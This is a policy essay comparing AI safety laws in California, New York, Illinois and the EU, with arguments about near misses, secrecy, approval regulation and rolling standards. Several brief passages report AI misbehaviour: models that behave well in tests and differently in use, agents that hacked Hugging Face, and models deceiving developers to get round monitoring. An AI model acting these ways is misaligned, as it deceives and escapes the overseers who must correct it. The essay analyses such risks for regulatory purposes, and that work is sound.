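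The first condition is that small failures and disasters have the same causes. More than 60 years before the guidelines appeared, Heinrich proposed that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People later called this ratio a law, but it was only an estimate. Even an accurate ratio would be a poor guide to the risk of disaster if the causes differed. For example, a chemical plant can halve the number of people who trip on its stairs without making an explosion less likely.

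Drug regulators face a similar problem when they use "surrogate endpoints". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how regulators may approve a cancer drug because it slows tumour growth, since waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Experts still argue about this practice, but they can check later whether the surrogate predicted survival. Nobody can check a filter's score this way, because that would require data from a series of pandemics, so the case for using the score has to rest on an understanding of how an attack would work.

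That case is fairly good for misuse. A person who wants a model's help with a pathogen has to get past its safeguards, so an attack that succeeds in a test would also be an early step in a real disaster. The case is weaker for the danger that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the possibility that training encourages advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. If that happens, a good test result could be evidence of the problem the test was meant to find.

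Tests also have to cover the right scenarios, and people tend to test for what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell mention the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They connect this to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

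Finally, somebody has to notice a near miss and tell others enough about its cause for them to learn from it. METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation, published in August 2026, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers can use such a report to look for the same weakness in their own systems if their agents and test environments are similar enough. The report exists only because people detected the intrusion and outsiders got access to the evidence.

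### Three kinds of secret

AI laws let developers redact some of what they publish, but who should be kept from seeing the information depends on why it is secret. Trade secrets are worth protecting from competitors, and security details are worth protecting from attackers. Classified information belongs to a government, which might withhold it even from the developer. The table shows who could plausibly see each kind of information safely.

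| Kind of secret | The public | The regulator | Rival firms | What fails if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as how a filter works | Thresholds, test results and a general description | Everything, in confidence | Results and the general approach, without the design | Peer review: nobody can tell why one firm did better |
| Security details, such as attacks that succeed | How many attacks testers tried and how many worked | The attacks themselves, on secure systems | The attacks, through vetted staff, once the affected firm has had time to respond | Revision: new attacks never enter the common test |
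| Classified information, such as the hardest step in making a weapon | The fact that an agency ran a test, and its overall conclusion | Everything, if its staff have clearance | What cleared employees need to protect their own models | Setting the goal: outsiders cannot judge whether the measure fits the threat |

Trade secrets are easiest to handle when the aim is only to enforce a limit, because a regulator can check a firm's result without revealing how the firm achieved it. They are harder to handle when the aim is for firms to learn from each other. In the earlier example, B and C could learn, without seeing Developer A's code, that its filter checks whole conversations, but a subtler advantage might depend entirely on details that A would never agree to share.

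Rivals often have the best reason to see security details, since an attack that works on one model may well work on others. The public needs less detail, but a success rate alone is not enough. Someone also has to confirm that the attacks included unfamiliar ones, which an outside tester could do without publishing the attacks.

Where information is classified, the government would know more than the developer, reversing the usual relationship. A government laboratory might know which piece of advice would most help a weapon-maker, and write test questions about it that the developer never sees. The developer might then learn only that its model had failed, and have to change its safeguards without knowing why. Campaigners and academics could not judge whether the threshold was too loose.

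In practice, a single document can contain several kinds of secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November report, and Infobae writes that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

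Redacting for commercial reasons protects Anthropic, while the other reason for redacting could protect everyone. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without reading the redacted passages. A regulator with both the redacted and full versions could judge which redactions were justified, which is a strong argument for giving it the full text even if the public never sees it.

Reviewers with confidential access can still criticize a company publicly. METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic had shown it, including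 five passages missing from the public version, an internal review of the report and some monitoring results. Readers could not see all this evidence, but they learned that an informed outsider disagreed with the company.

The same method can cover several competitors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess individual companies and combine the results into public industry-wide reports. METR later said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given it non-public evidence and received a private report. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

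This resembles the confidential peer reviews that operators use in nuclear power. But for a rolling standard, a regulator would also need each firm's results, because an industry-wide summary does not show which firm did best. It would also need a way to compel firms to take part, because the firm with the most to hide can decline if access is voluntary.

### What competitors may tell each other

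Antitrust law limits how much information firms can share with each other without a regulator. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar prohibition. Competitors can sometimes exchange information legally, but an exchange becomes more suspicious when it could help them coordinate prices, output or plans.

If Developer A warns B and C about a new attack, it has a good defence, because the warning makes all three products safer and leaves the firms free to compete. Exchanging release dates or planned spending on safeguards would be riskier. If they agreed that none of them would try to do better than 5 per cent, they would be restricting competition on safety. An agreement to delay dangerous models might have a much better motive, but it would still hold back products, and the firms could not be sure how a court would judge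 it.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by sharing only old figures or averages, but a rolling standard needs recent figures for each firm. The obvious solution is for every developer to report separately to the regulator, which then publishes the new limit and passes on any technical lessons it considers safe to share. Legislators could also write an exemption for exchanges about safety, but they would have to define it narrowly enough that firms could not use it to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

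### Reasons to look for less

A developer that must act on every danger it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly, as well as a reason to promise less. Modest promises are public, so outsiders can notice them more easily than they can notice that a firm never ran a test.

Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of attacks. A firm that tries 30 attacks has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none succeed, but with 300 attacks the chance falls to 5 per cent. If the regulator looks only at the observed failure rate, the firm does better by testing less.

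The regulator could address this problem by using the rule of three to judge each firm by the upper bound on the attack success rate that its test supports. Thirty attacks with no successes would count as 10 per cent (3/30), and 300 with no successes would count as 1 per cent. A firm with a good filter would then benefit from trying more attacks, and a firm that had tried only a few could not claim a perfect score. The regulator would need to know how many attacks the firm tried, including those in any tests it abandoned. The attacks would also have to differ, since 300 versions of the same attack provide little more evidence than one.

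Better scoring doesn't help with dangers that have no test. A firm that suspects a new kind of risk may prefer not to investigate it, because its competitors won't have to spend anything on the problem until somebody proves it is real. Peer reviewers could ask what a developer had decided not to study and why, but they would need access to its internal discussions to know whether the answer was complete.

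### Experiments that teach the wrong people

The problem so far has been a shortage of useful knowledge, but experiments can also produce knowledge that does harm. Livermore's *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017) makes this argument about American states, which people often praise as laboratories for policy. He distinguishes "deliberative" information, about whether a policy improves people's lives, from information about political preferences and incentives.

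When towns began to ban smoking in bars, for example, other towns could learn whether the bans hurt local business, and tobacco companies could learn which arguments against the bans won sympathy. A town that experiments experiences only part of the benefit or harm that comes from what others learn. Livermore concludes that, without coordination, states will tend to produce too little useful information, too much harmful information, or both.

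Wiseman and Owen (2018), in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, describe the shortage in similar terms. States avoid risky experiments and wait for their neighbours to pay for the ones they want to copy. Wiseman and Owen's main counterexample is soil conservation, where the US Department of Agriculture built research stations, tested farming methods and demonstrated them to farmers. An AI regulator with its own laboratory could likewise pay for safety tests that no single developer would fund. But attackers study AI safeguards and look for ways around them, a problem that soil conservation did not face.

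Livermore writes about governments and leaves open whether his argument applies to private firms, but it seems to fit AI safeguards well. If firm A's filter becomes the standard and everyone copies it, attackers need to defeat only one design, and whatever they learn from A's model will help them against B's and C's. A regulator that lets firms use other, equivalent methods would preserve some variety. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is similar, because an explanation of why AI progress is speeding up could also show competitors how to speed up.

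This is not a general case for secrecy. Livermore wants governments to encourage experiments likely to teach useful lessons and discourage the others, but he admits that it is hard to tell them apart in advance. Local experiments with smoking bans mostly helped supporters of the bans, since studies typically found little or no damage to business and politicians who backed the bans faced little backlash. Someone who looked at the tobacco industry's lobbying power in the 1990s might have expected the industry to gain most from those experiments.

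### Approval before release

If a disaster would be too harmful for society to wait and learn from it, the obvious alternative is to make developers show first that their systems are safe. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way.

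The main attraction of approval regulation is that it delays a model's release when nobody knows enough about the risks. A rolling standard lets a developer release a model that meets the current limit, even if the limit overlooks a new danger, whereas approval regulation keeps the model off the market until an official has seen convincing evidence of its safety. The official has no more experience of AI disasters than anyone else, so the statistical problem remains.

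Requiring approval also gives firms a reason to run more tests. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator will probably demand more evidence than a firm would need to persuade itself. The firm also wants to keep the regulator's trust, because its future profits depend on products that still need permission. This incentive weakens once a product is on sale. Five years after FDA approval, drug companies in one study that Carpenter and Ezell cite had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

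Secrecy causes less trouble here because a company can hand over its evidence in confidence. But other firms may learn very little from a decision about one firm's model.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that approval regulation fits frontier AI, at least for now. A medicine stays the same molecule after approval, but developers and customers can keep modifying a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. It is not clear how much change should count as a new product. A failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it.

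Their most important objection is that the tests are not good enough. Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can injure people, such as damaging the liver, and can estimate the probabilities from large trials. AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. It may pose dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, or that nobody has thought of yet.

They also worry about enforcement, noting that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and that nothing comparable exists for AI developers. Large training runs need so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect them, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules, and the resulting harm might still spread across borders.

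Approval before release would also miss what companies do with models they keep for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the acceleration that METR found were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for some later modifications. That would address the danger earlier, but the regulator would have even less evidence about what the model can do.

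Carpenter and Ezell's answer to these difficulties is to learn from lighter forms of regulation, which is close to what experimentalists recommend. The FDA's powers developed slowly. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, review before sale came in the 1930s, and the duty to prove that a drug works followed in 1962. Better science and a series of crises made these changes possible. Carpenter (2024) suggested in an earlier draft marked as preliminary, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that AI policies might be easier to reverse than policies in other fields, which would make it easier to experiment with them. But reversing a policy does not undo the harm it allowed, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe risks may leave conditions that are hard to escape.

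Both approaches therefore need tests that measure the danger, inspectors who can see the full results, and enough time to develop the tests and train the inspectors. A legislature that already had a credible test for one irreversible harm, such as help with pathogens, could limit an approval requirement to that harm and use a rolling standard to improve the test. For dangers that nobody can yet measure, it would have to choose, with little evidence either way, between allowing the activity and stopping it.

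## What the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require

The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for severe risks and follow it. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to do that. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

A rolling standard needs a stated goal, comparable results, someone with the authority to compare firms, and someone who can then reset the minimum. The state laws supply a goal and some results, but they do not clearly authorize any official to raise the minimum. The European Commission has much stronger powers but is not required to use them this way.

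The table leaves out Illinois. Its law, SB 315, has requirements similar to those in California and New York but also mandates independent audits, according to The Paypers (2026), a trade publication.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for developers' duties, August 2026 for the Commission's enforcement powers |
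| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What developers publish | Framework, changes to it with reasons, and a transparency report for each new model | The same | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
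| What only the authorities receive | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full frameworks, full model reports and incident reports |
| Revision | Yearly review of the framework; 30 days to publish changes | The same; registration lasts two years | Yearly review of the framework; six-monthly updates on the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
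| Outside checks | None required | None required, but a university centre will help to review frameworks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also run evaluations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

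The ban on unreasonable risk would have let the state argue in court that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. For example, if a developer's protocol required action only when half of the volunteers assisted by its model could plan a pathogen, the attorney general could have argued that this threshold was too loose, even if the developer had followed the protocol exactly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

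Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify". It cited the tobacco industry, which knew its products were harmful long before the public saw the evidence. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but it favored publishing information about safety practices, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also advised letting officials adapt the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers.

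SB 53 followed most of this advice. The California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. SB 1047 was stricter mainly because it included a test of adequacy.

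Newsom's objection to selecting models by size applies equally to SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that it might then need to pass another law.

### What a California framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

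1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the test results
4. reviewing the results, and the adequacy of the safeguards, before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
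6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that the company carries out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers.

The developer has to describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. Thresholds of one in ten and one half both satisfy the second item. Under the fourth item, the developer itself reviews whether its safeguards are adequate.

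The first item could in principle lead to a common minimum. If the industry agreed that one in ten was best practice for pathogen tests, a developer with a looser threshold would have to describe how it approached that practice. This is a little like the "comply or explain" rules that experimentalists favor, except that no official can reject the explanation.

Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, whether the change weakens or strengthens the framework. A developer that loosened its threshold from one in ten to one half on 1 March could apparently release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and wait until 31 March to publish the change. An attentive reader might notice a discrepancy in the transparency report, but that report isn't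 due until the model is released.

Even so, the public gets a dated record of each change and the developer's stated reason for it. Under the earlier voluntary system, a developer had no legal duty to explain why it dropped a promise.

The second step of the cycle is reporting results, which developers do in transparency reports. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework.

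The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative part of the law does not set a standard format. One developer could report that 7 of 30 assisted volunteers succeeded, while another reported only that its model stayed below the threshold. Readers could not tell from these summaries which model was more dangerous. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures but explicitly does not require them to.

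The duty to comply with the framework is probably the biggest change from the voluntary system. A developer that promised to have outsiders attack its model for 200 hours but stopped after 50 would now be breaking the law. This duty also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to replace "we will test for 200 hours" with "we will test as appropriate". The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

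### What California keeps confidential

Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. These summaries can cover unreleased models, for which no transparency report exists yet.

The summaries about internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. The office must limit access to staff who need to know what the summaries contain. SB 53 also requires it to review developers' incident reports, but not these summaries. The office could therefore restrict access to a worrying summary and do nothing more without breaching the act.

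SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law, on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

A developer may redact the documents it has to publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

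The developer does not have to send that full text to anyone. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to start one, and the reason might be in the redacted passage.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and combine the information, so legislators may learn how many incidents occurred without learning which developer had the most.

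The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind requires no harm, and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A regulator that wants to learn from small failures will need other sources of information.

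Employees are one possible source of this information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. It also protects them if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Such an employee could use the second ground to report a developer whose framework was dangerously weak, even if the developer was following it. The attorney general would then know about the weakness, but SB 53 contains no penalty for it.

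### Who can judge and update California's rules

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, but not for having a weak framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

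The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, Developer C needed to spend $10 million on a better filter. If C had promised that filter in its framework, a single penalty would have cost it less than keeping the promise, even if the state was certain to find out. Bad publicity might cost C more than the fine. The total penalty might also be higher, because SB 53 does not explain how to count violations and a court could find several.

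SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. Someone injured in a disaster could still sue for negligence. A court might then have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which would mean judging their adequacy after the harm had occurred.

California's Department of Technology must consider recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. It must do this by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 does not require the department to compare frameworks or recommend a minimum threshold, and only the legislature can act on its recommendations.

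California's law aims to reduce catastrophic risk and requires developers to report some results. It leaves comparison to journalists, researchers and competitors, and raising the minimum requirements would take a new law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York also began with a stricter bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that produced the final text, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

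That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely. It has the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the same ten subjects for a framework and the same rule about publishing changes within 30 days. The amendment also removed the ban on unreasonable risk. Both states considered letting a court judge a developer's safeguards before a disaster, but neither state's final law does so.

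Some of the differences in wording favor the regulator. California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each subject. The codified New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. New York's attorney general might therefore be able to argue that a page of generalities does not comply. But that argument would concern only the level of detail, and a developer could describe a very loose threshold in great detail.

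New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. A company therefore can't wait for a long investigation to finish before reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state may share these reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general. As in California, the public has no right to see them. The redaction rules, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), are also nearly identical to California's. The amendment has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

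A more important difference is that New York has created a dedicated regulator. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and large frontier developers must pay its costs. In September 2026 the local radio station WRFA reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though specialists from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law.

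DIGIT also has more control than California's officials over what it receives. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to file, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

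New York requires large developers to register through an online portal by 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives DIGIT no power to refuse registration because a model is unsafe. A company that fails to register may have to pay $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes.

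In November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), it will bring together more than 80 scientists to evaluate advanced models and develop tools, measurements and standards for assessing them. The center's questions include whether people can manipulate a model and whether it can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The Paypers reports that the center will also work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit.

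This is the closest that any of the state laws comes to comparing firms. Scientists who read every framework can compare the thresholds, and may know whether the strictest one is practical. But the RAISE Act doesn't require this comparison or set any consequence for a framework that compares badly. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* adds that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it may never see their unreleased models.

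DIGIT may adopt regulations to implement the act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. DIGIT could plausibly require every large developer to report how many attacks it tried on its filter and how many succeeded, using the same definitions, which would make the results much easier to compare.

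It is more doubtful that DIGIT could then forbid any developer to exceed a 2 per cent failure rate. DIGIT is authorized to implement the existing provisions, none of which sets a maximum level of risk, and all the examples concern information. A developer challenging the limit in court would have a strong argument that DIGIT had exceeded its powers.

DIGIT can, however, recommend a limit. Starting in January 2028, its annual report to the governor and legislative leaders must include any updates it recommends to the act. Unlike California's Department of Technology, it can recommend changes to what developers must do as well as to who is covered. DIGIT could therefore gather comparable results and propose a new minimum, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

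Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amendment, has also introduced another *Act to amend the general business law* that would add third-party verification. The developer would hire the verifier, who would check whether the developer was following its own framework.

Federal policy could disrupt these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order by President Trump that suggests several ways to challenge them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit might make a small new office reluctant to interpret its powers broadly.

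### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires independent audits, which The Paypers describes as audits of safety compliance. The audits add a check by outsiders, who have to look for violations before anyone has complained.

Suppose the developer that promised 200 hours of attacks on its model stopped after 50. In California, the public would see a summary of the results and might learn about the missing hours only if an employee reported them. An auditor could ask for the testers' records and count the hours. With access to enough internal records, it could also look for tests that the company had started and abandoned.

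A compliance audit would not show whether 200 hours was enough or whether one half was a sensible threshold. It might make a weak framework look better, because "independently audited" sounds like a judgement about safety. The auditors' independence also matters, since a firm that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

Audits could still make a rolling standard more practical. A regulator that bases the minimum on the best reported result has to trust that result, and auditors can help verify it. For the standard to rise, auditors would also need to measure the same things at each company, and a state official would need the power to act on their findings. Some of the same questions apply to California's SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills about outside verifiers and auditors.

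### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act differs in structure because it imposes duties about the risk itself. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer could therefore publish a detailed framework, follow it fully and still break the law because its safeguards were inadequate.

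The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives guidance on the word "adequate", which is hard to apply without it. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show that their own methods are good enough. This is in effect another version of "comply or explain", except that the Commission can reject the explanation.

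Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a framework and applies it to each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people, which the US state laws do not include. The developer divides each risk into measurable tiers, explains which tiers it considers acceptable and goes ahead only if the model stays within them. Because the developer chooses the tiers, the code doesn't set a common threshold for pathogens either, but the developer must justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

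The AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework and a report on each model explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer must normally submit that report by the time the model goes on the market, and update it if circumstances change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part in the assessment. A developer does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

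The public may see less in the EU than in California. Signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. As a result, a regulator can compare most of the evidence, but most outsiders cannot. Other developers would learn from it only if the AI Office passed on general lessons.

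The EU's incident rules also cover more near misses. A developer has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt, so the AI Office should hear of thefts that a developer would not have to report in California.

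The code comes closest to a rolling standard in its references to the "state of the art". Signatories commit to state-of-the-art frameworks and model evaluations, and the code defines the term as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A method that satisfies the code today could therefore fail to satisfy it in two years, without any change to the text. Dorf and Sabel's rule works the same way, except that they expected a regulator to identify the best practice and announce it. The code has no regular procedure for this, so a developer might not learn that its methods had fallen behind until the AI Office objected.

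Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

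The Commission enforces the rules one case at a time, however. If it told one developer to reduce its filter's failure rate to 2 per cent, others would probably take notice, but the decision would not automatically bind them. To raise the minimum for everyone, officials would have to change the code or adopt formal technical standards. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, particularly as new standards emerge, and the Commission may adjust the computing threshold that determines which models are covered. The Act does not require an annual comparison of developers' results or a new minimum based on the best of them.

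The European rules might still raise the standard in the United States. The same few companies are subject to several of these laws, and many would find it convenient to write a single framework. If a developer tightened its threshold to satisfy the Commission and published the same framework in California, it would have to comply with the stricter threshold there too, and the attorney general could sue if it did not. A developer could avoid this by writing a separate, more modest framework for each jurisdiction.

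## Statistical evidence from pollution and drinking-water rules

The American AI laws make developers plan and disclose, but let them decide what level of safety is enough. US environmental regulators have used rules of this kind since the 1980s. The rules cover tens of thousands of factories and water suppliers, so researchers can often compare organisations that had to plan or disclose with similar ones that did not. The better comparisons suggest that the rules reduced pollution or violations by roughly 10 to 45 per cent. However, most of the figures came from the organisations, and some of them gamed the rules. None of these rules was a rolling standard, so the findings are evidence about planning and disclosure but not about raising a minimum standard.

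### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the disaster at Bhopal. Manufacturing plants that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report how much of it they release each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures for each plant. The inventory itself sets no limit on releases.

Reported releases fell by 43 per cent in the inventory's first eleven years. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, says that many people came to call disclosure rules the third wave of environmental law because the inventory seemed to have cut pollution solely by making firms disclose it.

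The 43 per cent is weak evidence for that belief. Plants across the country had to start reporting at the same time, so there was no group of similar plants without the duty to compare them with. There are also no comparable figures from before 1987 to show whether releases were already falling. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui studied petroleum refineries, where she could link the inventory to other data on each plant. Her work suggests that conventional limits on other pollutants may have caused part of the reduction.

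Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, instead tested whether investors reacted to the figures, using share prices from when the EPA first released them in 1989. Such studies compare a firm's actual return with the return predicted from the market's movement that day. If a share should have risen by 0.3 per cent and instead fell by 0.2 per cent, its "abnormal return" is minus 0.5 per cent. Hamilton found that firms in the inventory had negative abnormal returns, so investors had apparently learned something new from the release.

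Later research found that the firms whose shares fell most went on to cut their reported emissions most. This is consistent with investors putting pressure on managers, but the firms with the worst figures may also have had the most pollution they could cut cheaply. Publicity seems to matter more in some industries than in others. In data from 1996 to 2009, plants with more newspaper headquarters nearby had lower emissions, but only in industries that made consumer goods.

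### Whether the reports were accurate

The inventory records what plants report, which may differ from what they release. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. When firms reported large drops in emissions, the measured concentrations did not always show similar drops.

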